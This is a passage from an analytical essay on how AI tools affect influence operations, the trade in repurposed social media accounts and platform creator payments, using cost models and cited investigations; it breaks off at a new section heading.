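Foreign propagandists have long struggled with language. In Taiwan, fact-checkers could often recognise an operation from the mainland by its mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan. People there told Daepp and colleagues that AI helps operators avoid such mistakes. Ethan Tu, founder of the research organisation Taiwan AI Labs, described accounts that argued on a Taiwanese forum while also arguing in English in the United States. Tu considered them inauthentic because real Taiwanese users could not translate so quickly and well.

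People doing legitimate work also benefit. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant from northern India, said that local staff elsewhere in the country used ChatGPT to send him translations from their own languages. The English was broken but understandable, so he could now work in any part of India. The gain was uneven because AI was still weaker in many of India's smaller languages.

Daepp and colleagues report a similar change in formats. Taiwanese organisations saw content farms, which build online audiences for advertising money or for sale, move from text into video. Video is harder for fact-checkers to trace, and few of the fact-checkers interviewed were active on short-video platforms. The study included no creators in Taiwan. It relies on what people, mostly experts and insiders, said they did or saw, so it is better evidence of why operators find AI useful than of how much more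 they produce with it.

Investigations of influence operations also support this view. Michigan Public (2024) reported that two well-known networks, Russia's Doppelganger and China's Spamouflage, had used OpenAI's tools to write comments in several languages. Doppelganger had also used them to translate Russian articles into English and French. By late 2025, such use was common. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence operations while the quality of their content remained low. Graphika, the analytics company that published the report, said all nine operations studied had increasingly used AI for text, images, video and translations.

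AI translation helped a campaign in Argentina defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom the Argentine police had arrested. OpenAI found that the users worked mainly in Russian, though one, in Pakistan, worked in English. They used ChatGPT to produce news articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish, which they posted on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. Without AI, the campaign would have needed writers who knew the local Spanish. The pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts got fewer than ten reactions, but some articles appeared on the sites of regional Argentine news outlets.

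Operators can also take up local subjects. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills in American homes. Many Americans have honest opinions on this subject, so a foreign comment in natural English is hard to pick out.

AI seems to be worse at passing for a human writer when the material is very local. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, people in Britain took AI-written claims about a member of parliament for human writing about half the time. For a false story about a changed date for local elections, which the researchers showed only to Londoners, they did so 44% of the time on average. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

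### The objection that content was already cheap

Many operations already had more content than they could get anyone to read, so a sceptic can reply that the cost of producing it was not holding them back. DC Weekly filled its pages by copying long before it used AI. Some of the operations that Musser counted automated their posts without a language model, and many of the tweets from Egyptian and Saudi accounts were automated quotations from the Quran. AI could improve such posts, but it could hardly make them cheaper to produce.

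Operators in 2026 still use older methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake Israeli think tank that posted copied and misattributed academic work on its website. Another Russian operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT, but for other tasks, such as making fake leaked documents. They would have had little reason to hire researchers if they had needed only cheap text.

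Musser also doubts that propagandists always look for the cheapest method. Some work for bureaucracies that may reward a department for having more staff. Russian deepfakes remained rare for years after the technology existed, although analysts had predicted a wave of them in the 2010s. Musser suspects that ease of use matters more to propagandists than capability. If so, the arrival of simple chatbots may have had a larger effect than the fall in prices.

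The best reply to the sceptic is that only some kinds of content were cheap to produce before AI. Anyone could copy an existing article in its original language, but writing original text in fluent Argentinian Spanish, or a thousand differently worded comments, took many hours of skilled work. AI has reduced the cost of producing this original content the most.

Variety can also help an operation find an audience. Daepp and colleagues argue that content farms can now test more kinds of message to learn what different users respond to, and that troll groups can react faster when public attention shifts. This partly answers the view that demand is the limit, because even if total demand for misinformation is fixed, an operator who makes more attempts is more likely to find the people who want it.

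Recent evidence on volume is mixed. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that published large amounts of AI-made political video, some of it about events that never happened. But pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X seem to be posting less. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that the contractor Two Six Technologies found these accounts cut their posts by about half between 2024 and 2026, while using more languages and more images. The company's own summary, *More sophistication, less slop*, attributes the change to operators wanting to stand out from low-quality AI content and avoid detection. The company identified the accounts with a machine-learning model, so the trend could partly reflect which accounts the model detects.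 If the trend is real, these operators have used almost free text to make their output more varied, without posting more.

Making disinformation more plentiful or more varied does not guarantee that people will read it. In another case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user connected to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six X accounts each posted one of them. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57.

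## The view that AI-made content builds audiences that disinformation can later use

The large differences in views between the Rybar tweets probably came much more from the accounts' followers than from the tweets' wording. If AI makes followings easier to build, it could increase exposure to disinformation even when humans write every false claim.

### Five premises and a conclusion

Cuevas and colleagues make this argument in a few sentences near the end of their study of repurposed YouTube channels. They offer it as a qualification to the claim in *Misinformation reloaded?* that AI is unlikely to raise demand for misinformation. Their reasoning has five premises:

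1. AI makes it cheap to produce content that attracts followers.
2. It does so on many subjects and in many languages, so people can grow an audience with a chosen profile.
3. The people who grow these audiences can sell the accounts.
4. Most followers stay when an account changes its name and subject.
5. Some buyers show those followers disinformation.

They conclude that AI "may be helping increase the demand for disinformation indirectly".

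People can clearly sell social media accounts. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Acharya and colleagues (2024) studied 11 marketplaces that offered accounts on X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and examined 11,457 of the accounts. They point out that a scammer who buys an existing audience skips the work of building one. Cuevas and colleagues argue on economic grounds that marketplaces make it safer to buy an audience from a stranger, because they now offer escrow, seller reviews and help with disputes. When buying gets easier, they add, some people start to specialise in selling, as has happened in other kinds of cybercrime. A specialist who grows facts channels to sell need not know or care how buyers use them.

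The evidence for the other premises is weaker. Subscriber counts rose on average after a channel changed identity, but some existing subscribers may have left and been replaced by new ones. About half of the repurposed channels from Fameswap later posted policy-sensitive content, but nobody checked how much of it was false.

Cuevas and colleagues did not measure whether AI helps people grow audiences with a chosen profile. One of their findings suggests that buyers care little whether a channel's audience suits what they plan to post. The category a seller gave a channel had little to do with what the channel later posted, and channels about food or motivation turned to policy-sensitive subjects as other channels did. Buyers may still choose an audience by language or country, which the seller's category would not show.

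It is also unclear how much of this trade involves AI. The researchers found AI-made content on 11% of the repurposed channels from Fameswap, compared with 2% of ordinary channels. They relied on channels to disclose their use of AI, so the true shares are probably higher. If the disclosures were complete, about nine in ten of these repurposed channels had no AI-made content before or after the change. The trade does not depend on AI, although AI could make it bigger.

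### AI images on stolen Facebook pages

Cuevas and colleagues cite DiResta and Goldstein's (2024) study of Facebook, *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, as evidence that people use AI to harvest audiences. The study examined 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 81,000 followers, and 50 of the pages had changed their names, often from names about an entirely different subject.

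In several of these cases, people had built the original audience without AI, and the AI-generated images came after the page changed hands, which is the reverse of the order in the argument. A page called "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band, Rock the Nation USA, and had about 9,400 followers. Somebody took it over, renamed it in late December 2023 and began to post AI-generated images. The band's booking agent said the page had been hacked. Other pages in the study had once belonged to a church in Georgia, a windmill seller and a business offering services for horses.

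Life Nature then gained more than 300,000 followers in a week, a far larger audience than the first stage produced. A later buyer could use that audience, though the growth may not be real. DiResta and Goldstein noticed that some pages gained huge numbers of followers before posting anything that could explain it. If sellers inflate their counts with fake accounts, a buyer gets fewer potential viewers than advertised.

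The study is decent evidence that AI images can attract attention cheaply, but it offers little evidence that disinformation can later use the audiences they build. The spam pages sent people to websites full of advertising, and the scam pages offered products that did not exist or tried to obtain personal details. Some pages seemed to be collecting followers for a purpose that the researchers could not identify. DiResta and Goldstein argue that spammers and scammers often adopt a technique before political manipulators do, so their observations, which end in early 2024, may not be a good guide to later years.

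### Is it supply or demand?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay treat special access to false content as a difference in supply, and a tendency to seek it out as a difference in demand. On those definitions, when a channel of entertaining facts is sold and repurposed to spread political falsehoods, supply changes. The subscribers' interests stay the same, but false content now reaches them without any effort on their part. They may watch more of it without wanting it more than before.

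"Cheaper distribution" is therefore a better name for the effect than "indirect demand". The distinction matters because the two effects would contradict different claims in the demand view. If AI raised demand, Simon, Altay and Mercier would be wrong that people's appetite for misinformation limits how much they consume. If AI makes distribution cheaper, they may still be right about that, but they would be wrong that AI leaves the cost of reaching people unchanged. Cuevas and colleagues' argument is a much better objection to the second claim than to the first.

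The right remedy also depends on whether followers want a repurposed channel's new content. Cuevas and colleagues want YouTube to notify the subscribers of large channels when a channel's identity changes, and to let anyone look up its old names. This should work well if the followers never wanted the new content, because many would leave once they knew about the change. It would achieve much less if they had come to like the content, and even removing the channel might then only send them elsewhere for more.

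Extra supply could still create demand over time, and researchers have already debated this possibility for YouTube. Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, suggested that the audience for far-right videos could have existed before the videos did, among people other media did not serve. They found that views of far-right videos peaked in 2017, well before YouTube changed its recommendations in January 2019 to demote such content.

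Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who later co-wrote the study of repurposed channels, was not convinced by an early version of the paper, and responded in 2019 in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*. He and his colleagues had found that users moved towards more extreme channels over time, which he thought a hidden audience could not explain. In his view, extremists had found a place where they could "draw in" new people. He added that YouTube had banned three of the five most viewed alt-right channels, which might account for the fall in views. Munger and Phillips accepted this finding about users as a useful description, but not as evidence of what caused the movement.

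The idea of a hidden audience is harder to apply to a repurposed account. People who chose to watch far-right channels may already have held far-right views. The followers of a facts channel chose it for facts, so if they later began seeking out conspiracy videos on their own, new supply would be a more likely explanation than existing demand that had not been met.

An experiment on political persuasion comes closest to testing this view. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five social media creators from August to December 2024. Some participants were assigned creators who talked mostly about politics from a progressive standpoint, while others were assigned progressive-minded creators who posted about subjects like food or fashion and occasionally brought up a policy issue.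 To make sure people watched, the researchers offered one group $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos.

Among the people offered quizzes, both kinds of creator moved policy opinions to the left by about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with creators who avoided politics altogether. The mostly apolitical creators posted far fewer political videos, so each one probably had a larger effect. Participants who trusted the creators and felt connected to them were persuaded most. People also kept watching after the payments stopped, which is consistent with a real change in demand.

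The experiment is good evidence that an audience gathered around food or fashion can be open to politics. But its creators kept their names, faces and usual subjects. A repurposed account drops all three and loses whatever trust followers had in the person behind it, though an AI-narrated facts channel may have had little such trust to begin with. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about accounts that keep their identity and slip in some politics than about accounts that change overnight.

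### The cost of a view from a bought audience

If the effect is one of supply, its size depends on how much AI reduces the cost of getting a post seen. Suppose that a buyer pays *A* for an account and publishes *k* posts that cost *c* each. The account has *F* followers. A share *s* of them stay after the change, and a share *v* of those who stay see any given post. Recommendations bring another *R* views per post from people who do not follow the account. The buyer spends *A* + *kc* and gets *k*(*Fsv* + *R*) views, so the cost per view is:

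(*A* + *kc*) / (*k*(*Fsv* + *R*))

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Let *A* be $731, the average of the sale prices disclosed on Fameswap, and let the account have 50,000 followers. Assume 90% of them stay, 5% of those see each post, and the buyer publishes 100 posts. Without recommendations, each post gets 50,000 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 2,250 views, or 225,000 in total for the 100 posts.

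If people write the posts at Musser's average of $0.44 each, the buyer spends $775, or 0.34 cents per view. Using AI to cut the cost of a post to $0.20 saves only $24, because the account makes up 94% of the $775. Halving the price of the account saves about $366.

| | Cents per view, no recommendations | Cents per view, 20,000 recommended views per post |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at $0.44, account at $731 | 0.34 | 0.035 |
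| Posts at $0.20, account at $731 | 0.33 | 0.034 |
| Posts at $0.20, account at half price | 0.17 | 0.017 |

AI matters to a buyer like this one mainly through its effect on the price of the audience. Cheaper posts would matter more to someone who publishes many of them, since at $0.44 each, about 1,660 posts cost as much as the account.

Cheaper content would also matter more for video, which takes longer to make than the short texts Musser's figures cover. On YouTube, it could matter as much as cheaper audiences. If a video cost $10 to make by hand and $1 with AI, which are again invented figures, AI would cut the cost per view from 0.77 cents to 0.37 cents even if the price of the account stayed the same.

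It is also uncertain whether AI will halve the price of an account, because sellers will pass on the savings from growing accounts with AI only if they compete on price. A buyer with disinformation to spread may also have to outbid a musician or a travel vlogger who wants the same followers. Cuevas and colleagues, however, think that audiences are becoming a commodity, with many similar accounts on offer that differ mainly in price. If they are right, prices should fall as AI brings in more sellers.

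### When the feed finds the viewers

If recommendations supply most of the reach, a cheaper account saves much less per view. With 20,000 recommended views per post, followers provide 2,250 of 22,250 views, or about a tenth. Halving the price of the account still halves the cost per view, but the saving per view falls from 0.16 cents to less than 0.02 cents.

A new account with no followers might also have received those 20,000 views. If so, its views would cost a thousandth of a cent each at $0.20 per post, and the $731 would buy only the extra 2,250 views per post. Few operators would buy an account on those terms, so cheaper audiences would do little to increase exposure. But if the followers' early clicks lead the platform's software to recommend a post more widely, buying the followers also brings many of the recommended views. Cuevas and colleagues mention this possibility but did not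 test it.

Their data suggest that followers are often a minor source of views. The repurposed channels from Fameswap averaged 188,898 subscribers and 114,474 views per video. With the retention and viewing shares assumed above, subscribers would account for about 8,500 of those views, or 7%. For subscribers to account for all the views, two thirds of those who remained would have to watch every video. The comparison is rough because a few very large channels pull up both averages and some of the videos probably date from before the change.

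Facebook had a similar experience with troll farms, groups that post provocative and false content in a coordinated way. An internal report found that pages run from Eastern Europe reached 140 million Americans a month before the 2020 election, according to Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021). Sydney Business Insights' *Facebook a trolls paradise* adds that 75% of the people reached had never followed any of the pages. Those people must have seen the posts through recommendations or other users' shares.

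The followings still had some use, since a quarter of 140 million is 35 million people. On Facebook as a whole, recommended posts from accounts that users weren't connected to supplied only 24% of feed views in the third quarter of 2023, according to Facebook figures that DiResta and Goldstein collected, but that share had tripled since mid-2021. If the trend has continued, a bought audience is now worth less relative to a post that the recommendation software favours.

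### How the demand camp could reply

A supporter of the demand view can accept that AI makes audiences cheaper and still expect little harm. Munger and Phillips observe that however cleverly a channel titles and tags its videos, people "will stop watching if they feel deceived or uninterested". Some followers will leave, and others will keep following but ignore the posts. If the share who see each post fell from 5% to 1% after the account was repurposed, the cost per view without recommendations would rise from 0.33 cents to 1.7 cents. Even if the account sold for half price, each view would cost 0.86 cents, more than the 0.33 cents for an attentive audience at full price.

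The followers who do watch may not believe what they see. Simon and Altay cite an online campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite research in which repeating a claim made people more likely to believe it, unless they distrusted the source. Followers are unlikely to trust a channel that has an unfamiliar name and has suddenly started posting about Ukraine.

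Even a successful video may add less than its view count suggests, if its viewers would otherwise have watched a similar falsehood elsewhere.

The reply is strong where followers notice the change and have no interest in the new subject, but weaker where the buyer has picked an audience likely to be receptive, as the Vox politician did. Even followers who never watch again can be useful, which the reply and the cost formula both leave out. DiResta and Goldstein cite research showing that a large follower count makes a page seem more credible, so fifty thousand indifferent followers could make an account more convincing to strangers who come across it in their recommendations.

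How indifferent the followers can be also depends on what the buyer wants the account for. A campaign to change public opinion has to persuade many people, but a scammer can recover the price of the account from two or three victims among 50,000 followers.

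## The view that platform payments drive the supply

According to the fourth view, creator payments explain much of the trade in accounts and most of the AI-made content. Some platforms pay only accounts that have enough followers, which gives people a reason to buy an account even if recommendation software would find most of the viewers anyway.

The technology news site 404 Media has put this view most strongly, in *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle*, published after X began to show where accounts are based. "Ivanka News" turned out to be in Nigeria, "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco and "Barron Trump News" in Macedonia. 404 Media accepts that AI tools have "supercharged" such work, but calls the platforms' payment programmes "almost entirely to blame" for it.

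### When another video is worth making

Suppose that a video costs *c* to make and gets *V* views. The platform pays *r* per view, but only with probability *p*, since the account may not qualify or may lose its payments. The video also earns *o* from other sources, such as commissions. Someone working for money will make it if:

*V* × *r* × *p* + *o* > *c*

If payment is certain, a video that gets 5,000 views on a platform that pays $1 per 1,000 views would earn $5. With the same invented production costs as before, $10 by hand and $1 with AI, and no other income, the handmade video would lose $5 and the AI-made one would make $4. Without payments, the AI-made video would lose $1.

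In this example, the video is worth making only with both AI and payments, so the payments are not the sole cause. But a platform can stop paying, while nobody can withdraw AI models that people have already downloaded. The example also suggests that partly restricting payments would achieve little. If a new rule cut the chance of payment to 30%, the AI-made video would still bring in $1.50 on average, more than it cost.

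### What the platforms pay for

YouTube and X publish the entry requirements for their payment programs. The figures below come from YouTube, Music Business Worldwide's *New YouTube creators will need 8,000 watch hours to start earning*, and X's *Creator Revenue Sharing* and *Original Content Rewards Program*.

| Programme | Followers | Recent viewing |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, advertising revenue | 1,000 | 4,000 hours in a year, or 10 million views of Shorts (short videos) in 90 days |
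| YouTube, new applicants from February 2027 | 1,000 | 8,000 hours in a year, or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days |
| X, until September 2026 | 500 verified | 5 million impressions in three months |
| X, since September 2026 | 500 verified | 500,000 impressions from verified users in 90 days |

YouTube shares advertising and subscription revenue with creators. From the subscription pool, for example, it pays them 55% for long videos and 45% for Shorts. X now pays for views by its paying subscribers in the main feed. It does not pay for posts that were made by automated means, contain disinformation or have a Community Note (a correction written by users) that other users have rated helpful.

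X pays people in more than 110 countries and territories, including every country that 404 Media named except Russia. This overlap fits a financial motive, although a list that long would cover most places anyway. YouTube does not pay channels whose payment accounts are based in Russia.

Facebook has run its bonus programme by invitation, and Gizmodo reports that an account can get invited by posting consistently. TikTok rewards videos that go viral and pays commissions to people who advertise goods in its shop.

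### Why a threshold gives an account a price

An account earns nothing from the programme until it passes the threshold, and can then earn money at once. A buyer may therefore pay for an account that already qualifies without caring who follows it.

Suppose that a qualified account earns *m* dollars a month and the buyer expects to use it for *H* months. Someone who starts from nothing needs *T* months to qualify and succeeds with probability *q*. Buying brings in *mH*, and growing an account brings in *qm*(*H* − *T*) on average. Ignoring the cost of growing it, the most a buyer should pay is:

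*mH* − *qm*(*H* − *T*)

If the account earns $100 a month for a year, and a beginner has an even chance of qualifying after six months, the buyer should pay up to $1,200 − $300 = $900. That is more than the average disclosed price on Fameswap, $731. The formula does not include the followers' interests. This could explain why the category a seller gave a channel had so little to do with what the channel posted after the sale, though a propagandist who just wanted many followers might choose channels the same way.

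YouTube's new threshold will be a good test of whether payments drive the trade. It doubles the hours required over the same period, so a channel with a steady 5,000 hours a year qualifies today but never would under the new rule. Channels already in the programme are exempt. If a beginner's chance of qualifying fell from 50% to 25%, the most a buyer should pay for a channel that already qualifies would rise from $900 to $1,050. If payments do drive the trade, these channels should become more expensive after February 2027.

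The calculation assumes that the payments continue after an account is sold, which is far from certain. YouTube keeps checking the channels in its programme, including their main theme and newest videos, and X reviews each application and verifies the applicant's identity. Both also require recent views, so having many followers who no longer watch would not be enough.

### The people who do the work

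404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* found that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images. They learned the work from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. In one Hindi lesson, Gyan Abhishek showed "Anita Kumari", a page with 112,000 followers that posted AI-made pictures of starving children and emaciated adults. He recommended such images, saying Indian audiences were "very emotional". He also praised a page of AI-made houses shaped like animals because most of its viewers were American, and advertisers pay more to reach Americans. This higher rate gives people in other countries a reason to make content for Americans, and perhaps to pose as Americans.

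His figures may be unreliable. He said that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes and that a photo with 700 likes must have earned $100, but at that rate it would have earned $70. People who teach others how to make money also have a reason to exaggerate the earnings. Meta, which owns Facebook, said it encouraged creators to use AI tools for high-quality content that met its standards, according to Sherwood News.

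*'Side job, self-employed, high-paid'* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) describes a similar business in China. The researchers, from Queensland University of Technology, interviewed Xiaonan, who had started making AI content after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, and told more than 1,000 viewers of his live-streamed tutorial that he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in July 2024. He and two partners also sold classes, and he charged for access to a chat group where he shared his prompts and headlines. Many of his students were housewives, college students or unemployed. Other creators told the researchers that they also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street.

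The courses complicate the view that platform payments drive the supply. People buy them because they expect platforms to pay, so sales would probably collapse if the payments ended. But teachers profit even if most of their students never earn anything, so the courses could draw more people into making AI content than the payments alone would justify.

For some people, the payments far exceed local wages. A student named Garilao told Michigan Public that his AI videos had earned $9,000 from YouTube in his best month, more than a year's pay in the entry-level work he expected to find after graduating. He also said he made them mostly for entertainment, so he might have made some of them without payment.

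These interviews are good evidence that money attracts people to AI-made content, but hardly any of that content was political. Platform payments can explain disinformation as well only if false political content also pays. A network of 26 YouTube channels that DFRLab investigated suggests that it can. In 2025 several of the channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan. They later switched to Ukraine within a short time of each other, and some then moved on to Iran. DFRLab thought this pattern was consistent with testing which subjects drew the most engagement. Advertisements ran on the videos, though DFRLab could not determine whether the channels received any of the money. The oldest channel dated from 2007, and the researchers suspected that it and other older channels had been repurposed in 2025.

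### Commissions and the Temu advertisements

Creator payments are only one source of income. The operator of La Verdadera Izquierda earned commissions from Amazon years before AI-made content became common, and the platforms' own shops now offer similar commissions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) identified 11 accounts that had posted racist AI-made videos while advertising goods in TikTok's shop, usually for a commission of up to 20%. One video, with nearly four million views, showed South Asian people in a small boat and a man telling them they could come in only if they wore deodorant. The account that posted it sold energy drinks and air fryer liners. After the Bureau contacted TikTok, the company removed 23 videos and said three of the accounts had made sales through their listings. Most of the 11 therefore earned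 no commissions, although they may have hoped to.

Some of these programmes require fewer followers than advertising revenue does. YouTube opened its shopping commissions to partner programme members with at least 500 subscribers (Google, *Earn earlier*, 2026).

The largest sums involve Temu, the Chinese online retailer. In *Temu spent up to $962 million on ads*, Edwards (2026) reports research by Online Risk Labs, a Czech non-profit, on "partnership" advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In these, a creator recommends a product and links to it, and Temu pays Meta to show the post to more people. The creator receives a fee or a share of the sales. Temu spent up to $962 million on such advertisements in the EU and the UK from January 2025 to April 2026. Online Risk Labs thinks 73 of the 100 creators Temu promoted most are probably fake.

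The most prominent of them in the region was "Ya Lili", who had 183,000 followers on Instagram and a Facebook page under a different name. Her posts got more than a billion views over those 16 months. Of the top 100 accounts, 73 had changed their handle at least once, and one had done so 15 times. This does not make them repurposed accounts, because an account can change its handle and keep the same subject. But an account that sells whatever Temu stocks has little need for a stable identity.

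The $962 million is an estimate of what Temu paid for advertising, based on view counts and average advertising prices. How much the fake creators received is unknown. Online Risk Labs found that 28 of the top 100 accounts were based in Russia, where neither YouTube nor X pays creators. Advertisers' money can therefore reach people whom some platforms do not pay. The case does not directly involve political disinformation, and Edwards reports no evidence that Temu's advertisements were fraudulent.

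### YouTube restates its rule

If payments drive supply, people should make less of a kind of content when platforms stop paying for it. On 15 July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule the "inauthentic content" rule. The rule covers mass-produced videos, including AI-made ones that follow a generic template without adding the creator's own insights, and YouTube can stop payments to a whole channel that violates it. YouTube described the update as minor and said that such content had never been eligible for payment, so the update changed the incentives and can test this prediction only if YouTube also enforced the rule more strictly.

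AI-made channels were still thriving at the end of that year. Kapwing, a video-editing company, examined the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that posted only AI-made videos. Dömös (2026) reports in *Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* that these channels had more than 63 billion views and could have earned about $117 million a year.

YouTube then removed channels as well as withholding money. Of the 100 AI channels with the most subscribers, 11 disappeared and another five lost all their videos, according to Net Influencer. Together the 16 channels had 4.7 billion views and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year. Kapwing took the earnings estimate from Social Blade, a statistics website, so it does not prove that YouTube had been paying them. A YouTube spokesperson said the company had terminated several channels for breaking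 its spam rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?*. Terminating a channel removes its audience as well as its income, so these cases cannot show what losing income alone would have done.

Of the 26 channels that DFRLab studied, 23 were still active on 23 March 2026, eight months after the rule's new wording took effect. Similar channels had appeared during the research.

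In July 2026 YouTube again clarified its existing payment rules (Southern, 2026, *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*). It named three kinds of content that could make a channel lose its payments, which TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則* (2026) lists as low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative videos, and videos in which AI-made characters discuss sensitive subjects. Five of DFRLab's channels had AI-made news presenters, so they seem to fit the last category. A second clarification within about a year suggests that the first had left many creators, or YouTube's own reviewers, unsure what the rules covered.

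The latest enforcement figures are much larger. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* describes a paper by Google researchers about software that looks for groups of accounts using the same AI-generated template and removes each group together. In six months it terminated 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups, and appeals overturned fewer than 1% of the decisions. Outlook Respawn points out that Google has not confirmed that the "major online video platform" in the paper is YouTube. The low overturn rate may also overstate the software's accuracy, because some people whose channels were wrongly removed may never have appealed.

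Stricter enforcement can hurt people who don't use AI. In *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, Constantin (2026) reports complaints from creators who make their own videos but never show their faces.

### X stops paying for undisclosed AI war videos

X announced a clearer change on 3 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that anyone who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated would lose their payments for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. X would find violations through Community Notes and data that AI tools leave in video files. 404 Media (2026) reported that the videos could stay up.

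The next day Bier said X had found a man in Pakistan running 31 hacked and renamed accounts that posted AI war videos, and spoke of "eliminating the incentive", according to The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos*. However, Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* reports that the rule applied only to AI-made videos of armed conflict posted by people in the payment programme. It did not cover old war footage or video game clips, which people had passed off as news for years.

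Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, their newsletter on digital deception, estimated how many violations Community Notes could catch. They found 11 posts with AI-made images or videos of the war on which X displayed a note because users had agreed it was helpful. Another 38 such posts had proposed notes that too few users had rated. The first group had more than 36 million views and the second 47 million. Notes would have flagged about 22% of these posts, which had some 43% of the views.

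The notes dated from before Bier's announcement, so those percentages describe the rule's likely reach. They may also understate the risk to frequent offenders. If each post had an independent 22% chance of a displayed note, someone who posted ten would have an 8% chance of avoiding one. But the sample includes only posts on which somebody had proposed a note, so the true chance could be lower. If it were 5%, the same person would have a 60% chance of avoiding a note.

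The evidence from after the announcement is less exact. About a week later, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told the news agency AFP that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI-made content about the war. Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown*, which carries the AFP report, adds that X did not answer when asked how many accounts had lost their payments. A video of the Burj Khalifa in flames had more than two million views, and one paying subscriber ignored Bier's request to label it.

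These reports show that the rule did not quickly stop the videos. They do not refute the payments view, because nobody compared the number of videos before and after the change, and many of the people posting them were not in the payment programme. A week is also a short time for people to notice that they have stopped earning.

X has since replaced the whole programme. Its head of creators, Allegra Jacchia, said the old incentives had become "misaligned" because some people were reusing other people's content to earn money (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*). The new programme opened in September 2026 and kept the war-video rule.

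Suspending payments on one account can also give its owner a reason to buy another, just as the Vox politician bought an account when his own was blocked. YouTube forbids people to use other channels to get around a suspension, but it can enforce this rule only if it recognises that the same person is behind them.

### The argument from European law

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms, such as YouTube, to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including risks to civic discourse. DFRLab argues that this duty could cover large amounts of undisclosed AI-made political video that mixes real news with invented events.

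The same argument can be extended to payments. A platform that pays people to make such videos adds to the risk it is supposed to reduce, and it could lower that risk by changing whom it pays. This is reasonable, but the duty concerns a platform's systems as a whole. A regulator would probably need to show that the platform had failed to assess the risk or to take suitable measures, and a few payments to deceptive accounts would not establish that. A platform could also cite rules like YouTube's as evidence that it had acted, and the dispute would then be about whether it enforced them.

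Online Risk Labs has sent a report on the Temu accounts to the EU regulator and asked it to assess the risk. The European Commission has fined X about $140 million for breaching transparency rules, as The Express Tribune noted. But as of late 2026, it does not appear to have taken action against any platform over creator payments.

### Would disinformation survive without the payments?

Some people who spread disinformation do not need a platform's money. Google's *TAG Bulletin* for the last quarter of 2025 lists 1,054 YouTube channels that the company terminated in one investigation of influence operations linked to Russia. By then, YouTube no longer paid channels with Russian payment accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Google terminated 110 channels linked to Chile that supported one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and criticised another. A political client would pay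 for work like this even if YouTube paid nothing. Commissions and course fees could also keep commercial operators in business. The AI-made video in the earlier example, which costs $1, would still make a profit without creator payments if it earned $2 in commissions.

Defenders of the payments view can reply that these operations are small compared with the commercial trade. Google's researchers reported 130,000 terminated channels in six months, more than a hundred times the number in the Russian case. The comparison is rough, since a few political channels could reach more people than thousands of spam channels. Defenders can also point out that much of the other income passes through the platforms. TikTok runs the shop that paid the commissions, and Meta sells the partnership advertisements, so either company could exclude deceptive accounts from these programmes too. Amazon commissions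 and course fees would be harder to cut off.

Ending the payments might also affect political buyers indirectly, because fewer people would grow accounts to sell. But it would drive away many of the buyers who want accounts for the income, and with less competition, a propagandist might pay less than before.

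## How well AI-made content attracts followers across subjects and languages

The first disagreement among the four views is whether AI makes it easier to attract an audience or only to produce content. If it only makes content easier to produce, Simon, Altay and Mercier are right that reaching people remains the bottleneck. The first two premises of Cuevas and colleagues' argument hold if AI also makes it easier to attract followers on many subjects and in many languages. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who found accounts full of AI-made content and counted their views and followers.

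### Automated accounts on TikTok

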